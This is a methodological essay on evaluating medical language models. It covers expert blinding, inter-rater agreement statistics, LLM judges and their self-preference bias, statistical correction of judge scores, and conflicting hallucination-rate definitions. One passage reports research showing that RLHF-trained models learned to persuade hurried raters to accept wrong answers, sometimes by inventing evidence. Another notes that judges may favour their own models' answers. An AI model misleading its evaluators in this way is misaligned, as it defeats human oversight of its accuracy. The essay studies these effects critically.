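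In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) used both weak and strong anchors on the same form. Six diabetes specialists scored answers to patients' questions about their glucose readings. For qualities such as accuracy and empathy, the scale ran from "very poor" to "excellent", and raters had to interpret the points in between themselves. The safety flag was more precise, with a one meaning a minor concern that required revision before clinical use and a two meaning unsafe or clearly contraindicated advice. The team also clarified two of the quality criteria during rating, so scores from before and after may not be fully comparable.

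Training the scorers is the usual way to find such problems before they affect the results. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which used questions about the German guideline on oral cancer, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) had three specialists score ten pilot answers together and discuss where they differed. QUEST's worked example also includes two hours of training and a trial round of ten outputs. Tam and colleagues could not judge how common such training is, because the studies behind QUEST reported too little about it.

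### Blinding, and whether it worked

In a blinded evaluation, raters don't know which answers came from the model. Of the 142 studies behind QUEST, 41 reported using blinding, 20 didn't use it, and 80 gave no information. In the diabetes review, six of 24 studies reported full blinding and four reported partial blinding. The other 14 either didn't report blinding or didn't use it.

The blinding in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) was thorough. Its 108 physician raters scored records of clinic visits without knowing whether the treating clinician had an AI assistant. They also knew nothing about the assistant or the study's hypotheses, so they had no reason to favor a particular result.

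Experts can sometimes tell where an answer came from even when the system's name is hidden. Vollmer and colleagues replaced the names of six systems with letter codes, but one system could search the guideline and cited it in 89.3% of its answers, far more often than the others. So they removed the citations and had the experts score the answers again. This time the experts also guessed whether each answer came from a system with access to the guideline, and 98.5% of their guesses were correct. Vollmer and colleagues concluded that blinding had failed and based their main claims on measures that did not come from the experts.

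The system with the most citations averaged 3.80 for accuracy in the first round and 4.78 in the second, although the team had removed only citations and similar references from the text. Vollmer and colleagues think the raters' expectations contributed. The increase of nearly a full point is more than twice ChatGPT's 0.4-point advantage in the invented hospital study.

The diabetes specialists could also usually tell who had written an answer, and 87.5% of their definite guesses were right. Raters who recognize an answer's source aren't necessarily biased, because they may be recognizing it by the answer's quality. Any bias could also favor human answers. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had Rwandan clinicians score answers to community health workers' questions. The odds of a higher score were 2.65 times as great for answers by fellow clinicians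 as for answers by models. This could be favoritism, or the local clinicians' answers could have been better suited to Rwanda. Because bias could favor either side, readers can't correct for failed blinding by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score.

### Settling disagreements

When two raters differ, a team can average their scores, bring in a third person or ask them to talk it over. In the study by Williams and colleagues, two clinicians scored each answer separately. If their scores differed by more than one point on any quality, they discussed the difference with a supervising clinician to resolve it. The team dropped the 18 cases they couldn't resolve.

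This is a reasonable way to reach a shared verdict, and expert committees write clinical guidelines in much the same way. But it makes the remaining scores look more consistent than the raters were. The procedure required every remaining pair of scores to be within one point, and it dropped the cases on which the clinicians disagreed most persistently. The team didn't record how scores changed during discussion, so nobody can recover the original level of agreement.

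QUEST has the same weakness. It tells teams to discuss, revise the instructions, retrain the raters and repeat until agreement passes a set threshold. If raters reach the threshold on answers they have already discussed, the figure partly measures how well they remember the discussion. Having them score a fresh set of answers would show whether the new instructions work. Papers should also report agreement from before any discussion. Many report no agreement figure. In the diabetes review, ten of the 24 studies gave an agreement statistic, five described only a process such as discussion, and nine had neither.

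### Kappa and agreement by chance

A simple percentage of agreement flatters raters who approve almost everything. Suppose two doctors each mark 180 of 200 answers as safe, and they give the same verdict on 170 answers, or 85%. If each had instead marked 90% of the answers as safe at random, both would approve 81% of them and both would reject 1%. They would agree 82% of the time by luck alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

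$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.17$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the doctors had each approved half of the answers, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Both doctors approved 165 answers and both rejected five. Each doctor rejected 20 in total, 15 of which the other had passed as safe. For a high-stakes use, this disagreement matters far more than the 165 answers both approved. Readers need these counts to see what the low kappa means in practice, since kappa can be low simply because bad answers are rare.

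Ordinary kappa treats scores of four and five as disagreeing just as much as scores of one and five. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more, and in the common quadratic version a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Williams and colleagues used the quadratic version and found an average kappa of 0.32 between pairs of clinicians. That is low for raters whose final scores never differed by more than a point, which suggests that most scores were bunched closely together.

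Some papers report a p-value for agreement, which is easy to misread. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), ten psychiatrists rated answers from three systems. They agreed very little, with a Kendall's W of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value was below 0.001, but this shows only that they agreed more than they would have by chance.

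### One rater or the average of several

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the raters. It comes in two forms, one for a single rater and one for the average of $k$ raters:

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2/k} = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

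Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between answers, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance that raters add through strictness, leniency and inconsistency. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of rater variance, so $\text{ICC}_k$ is higher than $\text{ICC}_1$ whenever there is any agreement.

Vollmer and colleagues report an ICC of 0.737 for clarity, for the average of three raters. Working backward gives the figure for one rater:

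$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{0.737}{3 - 2 \times 0.737} = 0.48$$

About half of the variation in one expert's clarity scores came from the rater, not the answer. The paper calls 0.737 "good", but under its preset thresholds, values from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate and 0.48 would be poor.

The next table compares this study with the diabetes study and with *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), in which four physicians rated AI-written health summaries. The diabetes study reports both forms of the ICC. The single-rater figures for the other two studies come from the formula above.

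| What the experts scored | Raters averaged | ICC for the average | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral cancer answers, accuracy | 3 | 0.959 | 0.89 |
| Oral cancer answers, clarity | 3 | 0.737 | 0.48 |
| Diabetes answers, overall quality | 3 | 0.529 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes answers, accuracy | 3 | 0.223 | 0.09 |
| Wearable summaries, relevance | 4 | 0.653 | 0.32 |
| Wearable summaries, harm | 4 | 0.416 | 0.15 |

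The higher figure applies only if the analysis uses the average of that many raters' scores. If the hospital team divided its 200 replies among three doctors so that each reply got one score, the single-rater figure would apply, even if the doctors had first tested their agreement on a shared sample.

The accuracy ICCs of 0.9 for the oral cancer panel and 0.2 for the diabetes panel may differ for reasons other than how careful the experts were. The oral cancer experts had a correct answer from the guideline, whereas the diabetes specialists had only the case materials and their own knowledge. The diabetes scores were also clustered near the top of the scale, and an ICC falls when the answers are of similar quality because $\sigma_A^2$ is then small.

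A pooled ICC also may not show what the raters agreed about. In the diabetes study, the single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.272 across all answers, but only 0.154 among the AI's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians'. The specialists agreed to some extent that the AI's answers were better as a group, but agreed much less about which answers within either group were good.

High agreement doesn't make scores correct either, because raters who share an expectation will agree with one another. In the second round of the oral cancer study, the experts' intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.965, but they could nearly always tell which answers had used the guideline.

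### Analyzing repeated ratings

Like the invented hospital study, the oral cancer study had far more ratings than questions, with 2,700 ratings in its first round for 50 questions. Each system answered every question three times, and three experts scored each answer. Differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy, since a hard question tends to produce a poor answer every time. One system's 150 answers therefore gave at most about as much information about its average accuracy as 62 answers to separate questions would have.

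A mixed-effects model gives each question, and often each rater, its own baseline, so that the effect of a hard question or a strict doctor isn't mistaken for evidence about the language model. Vollmer and colleagues ran such an analysis as a check, and the advantage of the guideline-searching system remained, although the failed blinding still affected that comparison.

Guo and colleagues modeled the scores with a baseline for each case and each rater, and found that the AI's answers scored 0.78 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87). That interval is remarkably narrow for six raters and 12 cases, and it depends on how they modeled the scores. They allowed some specialists to be stricter than others but assumed that all of them favored the AI's answers by the same amount. They also included no baseline for each answer, although three people scored each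 one. The AI's advantage is probably real for this panel, but how a different panel would score the same answers is much less certain than the interval suggests.

### Do experts reward style?

Preference tuning makes human scoring harder to interpret, because the people whose ratings were used to tune the model may have preferred an answer for its accuracy or for its length, confidence or warmth. People who later score the model for researchers may share those preferences.

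*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) documents the first half of this process. Training against a reward model built from English-language human preferences made answers more heavily formatted and much longer, well beyond the lengths in the reward model's own training data. Training against a multilingual reward model made answers slightly shorter, so whether answers get longer depends on what the raters liked.

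*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that such training can mislead people. It compared the same models before and after RLHF, which isolates its effect. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide whether it was right. With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, RLHF raised the raters' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was correct. With a reward model made for the task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. After RLHF, the models were better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence.

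These raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens properly. The question-answering model had only seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Specialists judging short answers in their own field should be harder to fool. But a busy doctor with many chatbot replies to score may be more like the hurried raters, though the experiment doesn't test that.

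Studies with clinicians have looked mainly at length and formatting, which are easy to count, and their results are mixed. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians asked their own questions and chose between answers from two unnamed models. Across 1,571 choices, the median length was 4,386 characters for the preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. When the analysis controlled for other features, bold text and lists still predicted the clinicians' choices, but length did not. Adjusting for style changed the models' ratings little overall, though it moved the top model to third place. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 choices, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in a fifth.

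In the Rwandan study, longer answers had only slightly better odds of a higher score, by a factor of 1.20 for each standard deviation of length. Experts in the pancreatitis study also gave longer answers higher scores. But *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* found that experts rated longer answers slightly lower for completeness and quality, and that length was unrelated to their scores for accuracy or safety. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, on vision loss from brain disease, found that longer or more structured answers did not necessarily score higher.

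Comparisons between models and professionals are especially hard to interpret because the two write so differently. The diabetes specialists were advised to write 150 to 250 words per answer but averaged 73, while the AI averaged 211. Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the difference in overall quality. The AI's lead was nonetheless about twice as large for empathy (1.06 points) as for accuracy (0.56) or adherence to guidelines (0.50). In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated answers by ChatGPT and Gemini above those of other therapists on all six qualities, and those answers also differed in length. Both results may show that the models wrote better answers, but they may also reflect how tersely professionals write when a researcher asks them for a dozen or more answers about fictional people.

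All of these results with clinicians are correlations, which can't establish that style misled anyone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of public votes on French chatbot answers, notes that adjusting for style, as an earlier ranking did, doesn't show whether style was a bias or a genuine sign of quality. A doctor may reasonably prefer a numbered list because it makes a dosing schedule easier to follow. A direct test would present the same medical content in several styles, assign the versions to experts at random and see whether style changed the accuracy scores they gave. If a confident tone raised the accuracy score of an answer with the wrong dose, that would be clear evidence of bias.

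Until such tests exist, the safest scores are those that style influences least. Listing each factual error and missing warning takes experts longer than rating accuracy out of five, but experts who are looking for specific mistakes are less likely to miss them because of a pleasant tone.

### When disagreement reflects real uncertainty

Agreement can be low even when a protocol is good, because good doctors often treat the same patient differently. If the evidence doesn't favor one approach, perfect agreement among a panel would misrepresent medicine. The wearable-data study attributes the low agreement in its own ratings of harm and personalization to natural variation in medical practice. Williams and colleagues go further, saying that medicine has no true definition of "correct" against which to check either people or models.

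The argument is sound for some questions, but a low ICC alone can't support it, because carelessness and vague instructions also lower the ICC. The diabetes study's results are hard to reconcile with the argument. Accuracy had the lowest agreement of the six qualities, even though its definition included the correct use of numbers that software can calculate exactly, such as the share of time a patient's glucose was in range. In the study of AI-written summaries, raters disagreed more about thoroughness as the patient's notes grew longer. The correlation was modest, but it seems to reflect the difficulty of checking a long record more than a dispute between schools of medicine.

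Researchers can find out why raters disagree by having them score some answers again a few weeks later without seeing their first scores. A doctor whose score changes is being inconsistent, but two doctors who each repeat their scores and still differ probably hold different views. Written reasons also help. In the diabetes study, 15 of the 23 comments on safety concerns were about who qualifies for a class of diabetes drugs under National Health Service rules, which raters can look up.

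If the disagreement is real, an average is the wrong way to report it. Suppose six doctors score a reply for safety, and four give it a five while two give it a one. A reader who sees only the average, 3.7, could conclude that the reply was mediocre and that no doctor was worried about it. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know that a third of the panel thought the reply was dangerous, and why.

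## Scoring by other language models

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. Researchers use one mainly because experts are slow and expensive. HealthBench, a test of medical chat models, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for scoring the replies. A physician who spent one minute on each criterion would need about 800 hours to score one model. A model judge does the same work cheaply, and fast enough for researchers to repeat it whenever the tested model changes.

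### How a model judge works

Researchers give the judge model a prompt containing the question, the answer and scoring instructions, and ask for a reply in a fixed format that software can read. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two scoring methods that are still in use. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison can detect smaller differences in quality, but the number of pairs grows from 10 for five systems to 190 for 20. Single scores avoid that problem but are more likely to change if researchers switch judges.

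HealthBench instead splits scoring into many small decisions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) print the prompt they used for it in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The judge sees the conversation and one criterion, and returns true or false with a short explanation. It never sees the points attached to the criteria, which a program adds up afterwards. Some criteria describe faults, such as wordiness, that make an answer lose points, so the prompt specifies that "true" means the answer has the fault, not that it is good.

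Some researchers combine several verdicts, either from different judges or from repeated runs of the same one. They usually take a majority vote on yes-or-no questions and average numerical scores. In pairwise comparisons, judges can favor whichever answer comes first, so Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the two runs picked different winners.

### What a paper should disclose about its judge

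A paper that uses a model judge should report the judge's exact version, the dates of use, the full prompt, the settings, the number of runs and how the researchers combined the results. Any of these can change the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical education study in which a judge marked leniently until the researchers told it to be stricter. Without the prompt, a reader can't tell whether an average of, say, 4.2 out of five reflects good answers or a prompt that allowed lenient marking.

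The paper should also show how well the judge agrees with experts on the same task, because good agreement on one task is weak evidence of good agreement on another. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed a study of medical concepts in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may therefore do badly on the flawed ones it is supposed to catch.

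Readers should also check how a study defined agreement. One judge in the same review matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The lower figure is more useful, since disagreement among the experts makes it easier to match at least one of them.

### Two reviews of model judges in health care

Two reviews from 2026 describe how medical researchers use model judges. They probably share some studies, so their counts shouldn't be added together. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies from a search that ran to January 2026. Thirteen had no human evaluators. The other 36 had a median of three, and only five studies had 20 or more. About 40% didn't report their prompts.

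Even the figure of 36 overstates the number of validated judges, because it includes studies in which experts looked over a sample of the judge's output without scoring the same answers themselves. Such a review can't show how often the judge and the experts agree.

Checks on the judges themselves were rarer still:

| Check on the judge | Studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Any test for bias | 13 |
| Effect of the order of answers | 3 |
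| Preference for its own or related models' answers | 2 |
| Preference for longer answers | 1 |
| Bias by patients' race, gender or income | 1 |
| Telling minor errors from life-threatening ones | 0 |
| Stability of scores over time | 0 |

The paper is inconsistent about demographic bias: its table lists one study that tested for it, but the paper later reports that none did. No study assessed the severity of errors, and this gap matters most in high-stakes uses. A judge that takes off one point each for a missing leaflet and a missed drug allergy could agree with experts on most answers and still be useless for safety. None of the studies examined whether the judge had the patient information needed to recognize advice that is safe for most people but dangerous for a particular patient.

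Li, Li and colleagues found 134 studies that used language models as judges, published from January 2023 to February 2026, with 46 from the last two months of that period. They recorded whether each study compared its judge with experts, but they don't report how many did, and they didn't record the number of experts. Eight studies used what the reviewers call calibration, which includes swapping the order of answers and testing for a preference for long ones.

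Across 13 studies, language model judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of answers, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported a Cohen's kappa (median 0.78), and 13 reported a correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' (median 0.69). These figures are encouraging, but they come only from researchers who checked their judge and published the result. Agreement was generally higher for well-defined tasks, such as checking facts in a hospital summary against the patient's record, than for open-ended ones such as counseling.

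Doctors don't agree with each other very well either, which is a good reason not to demand near-perfect agreement from model judges. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a panel of model judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. But this doesn't make a model judge interchangeable with a doctor. Doctors who disagree are often making different mistakes, and some of these cancel out when researchers average their scores. A single model judge can make the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind, and scoring more answers won't remove that error.

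### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, or those of related models, beyond what their quality justifies. Pombal and colleagues measured it by having 12 models both write answers and judge them. They counted how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all models also gets a ratio of 1.

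The problem occurred even when the criteria were clear. On a programming test, where running the code settles whether an answer is right, GPT-5's ratio was 20. This is less serious than it sounds, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts and the ratio compares two small error rates. The problem also doesn't seem to arise only because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest.

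On HealthBench, six of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, with GPT-5 the highest at 1.54, but four scored their own answers more harshly than others'. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, after adjustment for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, raised its own score by 10.9 points and lowered GPT-5's by 12.5. This put the two models level, although GPT-5 was more than 23 points ahead on the reference scores. Gemma 3 4B also raised the scores of two larger models in the same family by 8.5 and 5.8 points.

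The reference scores came from a majority vote of five models, not from physicians. GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the vote, so the HealthBench figures are weaker evidence than those from the programming test. However, every judge had a related model among the five, which probably hid some of the bias. When Pombal and colleagues left out the model related to GPT-5, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

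Self-preference varied by type of criterion and was among the strongest for emergency referral. If an answer fails to send a patient with chest pain to the hospital, a judge model is especially likely to score the answer too leniently when it generated the answer itself.

Similar preference training could produce this bias. If human raters rewarded a confident tone in both the judge and the tested model, the model will tend to write confidently and the judge will tend to score confident answers highly, whether or not they are correct. Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes, so a chatbot may have been trained to score well with a judge much like the one that later evaluates it. Pombal and colleagues didn't compare judges before and after preference tuning, and related models also share training data, so their results don't show how much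 of the bias preference tuning caused.

Self-preference probably affects many medical papers. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, and medical researchers also test OpenAI's products more than any others. If the hypothetical hospital team had a GPT model compare ChatGPT's replies with the physicians', any self-preference would count entirely in ChatGPT's favor.

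Using a judge from another developer helps, and so does a panel of judges. On the programming test, a panel of five reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20 to 4. But panels work well only if their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If three judges each err 15% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 6.1% of the time. Li, Akhtar and colleagues print 5.7%, which leaves out the case where all three are wrong. They estimate that with a correlation of 0.6 between the judges' errors, a plausible worst case for models from one family, the figure would be 11.4%, only slightly better than the 15% for a single judge.

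### Correcting the judge with expert scores

Researchers can use a judge model's scores without fully trusting them. They can have experts score a small sample of the answers, measure the model's errors on that sample and correct the overall result.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical screening to yes-or-no verdicts:

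$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $q_1$ is the share of good answers it accepts, $q_0$ is the share of bad answers it rejects, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimated true share of good answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers but also 30% of bad ones. It will accept 54% of answers from a chatbot whose answers are 40% good, and 78% from one whose answers are 80% good. The judge therefore overrates the weaker chatbot by 14 points and underrates the stronger one by 2, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24. The formula recovers the true figures. For the weaker chatbot, it gives (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.40.

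Uncorrected confidence intervals are also misleading. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge was badly biased.

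The correction adds the uncertainty of the expert sample to the result. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. For each judge, the human votes alone would have given a more precise estimate than the votes combined with the judge's assessments. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the combined estimate was more precise.

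The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the expert sample as in the full test. Self-preference can make this assumption false. If experts check a GPT judge only on physicians' replies, the team will underestimate how often it wrongly accepts ChatGPT's replies. Experts need to score a random sample of replies from each source, and the team should calculate a separate correction for each source.

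### How many expert reviews are enough?

Kim's framework estimates the average score that experts would give. A language model judge scores all $N$ answers, and experts score a random sample of $n$. The estimate is the judge's average over all $N$ answers plus the average difference in the sample, expert score minus judge score. If the judge's average is 4.4 and experts score the sampled answers 0.3 points lower than the judge on average, the corrected average is 4.1. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the same idea.

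To choose $n$, researchers first decide how many expert scores they would want if they had no judge, which Kim calls $n^*$. They also need $R^2$, the share of the variation in expert scores that the judge's scores can predict. The two designs are equally precise when

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}(1-R^2)\right], \qquad \pi = \frac{n}{N}$$

Suppose the hospital team wants the precision of 200 expert scores, has 2,000 chatbot replies and knows from a pilot study that $R^2$ is 0.7. Multiplying both sides by 2,000 gives

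$$10 = 1 + 0.3 \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 30, then $\pi$ is 1/31, and the team needs 65 expert reviews instead of 200. More judge scores would save at most five more reviews, because $n$ cannot fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here.

An $R^2$ of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, higher than most judges achieve. The next table applies Kim's formula to the correlations that Li, Li and colleagues collected.

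| Correlation between judge and experts | Expert reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 0.94 (highest in the review) | 26 |
| 0.84 (Kim's example) | 65 |
| 0.69 (median) | about 110 |
| 0.40 (lowest) | 171 |

Even a mediocre judge saves some work, but an overoptimistic pilot study leaves the team with too few reviews. If the team planned for an $R^2$ of 0.7 and it was actually 0.3, its 65 reviews would be equivalent to only about 92 expert scores, not the planned 200.

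Kim treats the experts' scores as correct and doesn't address experts who are unreliable. If the experts themselves reward a confident tone, the correction will move the judge's average score towards their bias.

The saving also applies only to estimating the average score. A random sample of 65 replies is even more likely than one of 200 to miss rare dangerous ones. Kim's framework lets researchers sample some groups of answers more heavily if they know each answer's chance of selection and weight the scores accordingly. The hospital team could have experts read every reply that the judge flags as unsafe. It would still need a substantial random sample of the rest, because the judge may share the chatbot's blind spots and fail to flag the resulting errors.

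## Metrics that do not measure what their names say

Papers usually condense scores from experts or model judges into a few named numbers, such as "accuracy" or "hallucination rate", but the formula behind a name may measure something else. Some papers use the wrong name, for example by calling an average rating "accuracy". Some names refer to several formulas, so two papers can report different quantities as the "hallucination rate". Even a correctly named and calculated metric can be poor evidence for a paper's claim, as when researchers argue that a summary is safe because its wording is similar to a reference text.

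### One model, three hallucination rates

Suppose a chatbot gets 600 of 1,000 medical questions right and 236 wrong, and declines to answer the other 164. Its "hallucination rate" depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it didn't get right | 236 / 400 | 59% |
| Questions it answered | 236 / 836 | 28% |
| All questions | 236 / 1,000 | 24% |

The 28% is the chance that an answer is wrong, which matters to a patient who has just received one. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers its patients will receive needs the 24%, the share of all questions that the chatbot answers wrongly. The 59% is how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Accuracy also depends on which questions are counted, since this chatbot is right on 60% of all questions but 72% of those it answers.

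Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that evaluates AI models, uses the smallest denominator. It also recognizes partly correct answers, so the formula is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of questions the model declined. By this definition, GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A reader who doesn't know the formula could easily conclude that most of the model's answers were false.

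The company describes this rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, which is only roughly right. Lucky guesses count as correct answers and drop out of the formula, while some wrong answers come from errors in the training data and aren't guesses. The rate can also rise as a model improves. A better chatbot that got 900 questions right, got 80 wrong and declined 20 would have a rate of 80%, even though it gave a third as many wrong answers.

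Medical researchers often use "hallucination" to mean information that doesn't follow from the source text, as *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found in evaluations of clinical summaries. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination if the patient's notes don't support it. The reported rate also depends on whether an evaluation gives each summary a yes-or-no verdict or counts individual errors. If 100 summaries contain 20 statements each, and 30 of the summaries have one unsupported statement, the rate is 30% of summaries but 1.5% of statements.

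The same model can have very different published hallucination rates. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI reported 4.2%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the figure in its launch post from 4.2% to 2% and then back again. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical documentation barely described the test and did not even give the number of items.

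That documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), defines a "response-level hallucination rate" as the share of responses with at least one factual error. OpenAI measured it on conversations that users had flagged for such errors, but the text doesn't connect this rate to the 4.2%. The two companies' figures may both be correct, but they come from different tests, so a reader can't convert one into the other.

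### Recovering the share of wrong answers

When a paper reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate, readers can often work out how many of all the questions a model answered wrongly. The paper that introduced the *AA-Omniscience* test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The hallucination rate must be a share of the 61% of questions that GPT-5 failed to answer correctly, not of all questions, because the two reported figures add up to 120%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of that 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

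The same test has a summary score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers. The net score is the accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, both in percentage points, so any two of the three published figures give the third. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $A$ is its accuracy as a fraction, then $A - 0.11(1 - A) = 0.54$, so $A$ is about 0.59.

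This arithmetic gives the last two columns of the next table, Gemini's accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of fully right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 2026 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
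| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 2026 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

The 2025 and 2026 results come from different sets of questions, so only results from the same year are comparable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 because it declined many more questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about five times as many wrong ones. The test's questions are deliberately hard, so none of these models would be wrong this often on ordinary questions.

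A net score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Med-HALT, a medical hallucination test for language models that Croxford and colleagues describe, gives one point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. If declining to answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. With the one-point penalty in *AA-Omniscience*, that threshold rises to 50%, but even this would be too low for a drug dose.

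The simplest remedy is to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* does for a test of short factual questions. One model declined to answer 52% of those questions and another declined 1%, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

### Accuracy and F1 when a condition is rare

For a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a patient's notes document a condition, researchers usually report accuracy or an F1 score:

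$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

True positives ($TP$) are cases the model finds, and false negatives ($FN$) are cases it misses. False positives ($FP$) are false alarms, and true negatives ($TN$) are notes it correctly passes over.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model can find a rare condition. If 5% of notes document the condition, as McKinney and colleagues point out, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case. Its F1 score is zero, because F1 ignores true negatives. But F1 also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes document a suspected cancer:

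| Model | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Flags many notes | 40 | 10 | 60 | 93.0% | 0.53 |
| Flags few notes | 20 | 30 | 5 | 96.5% | 0.53 |

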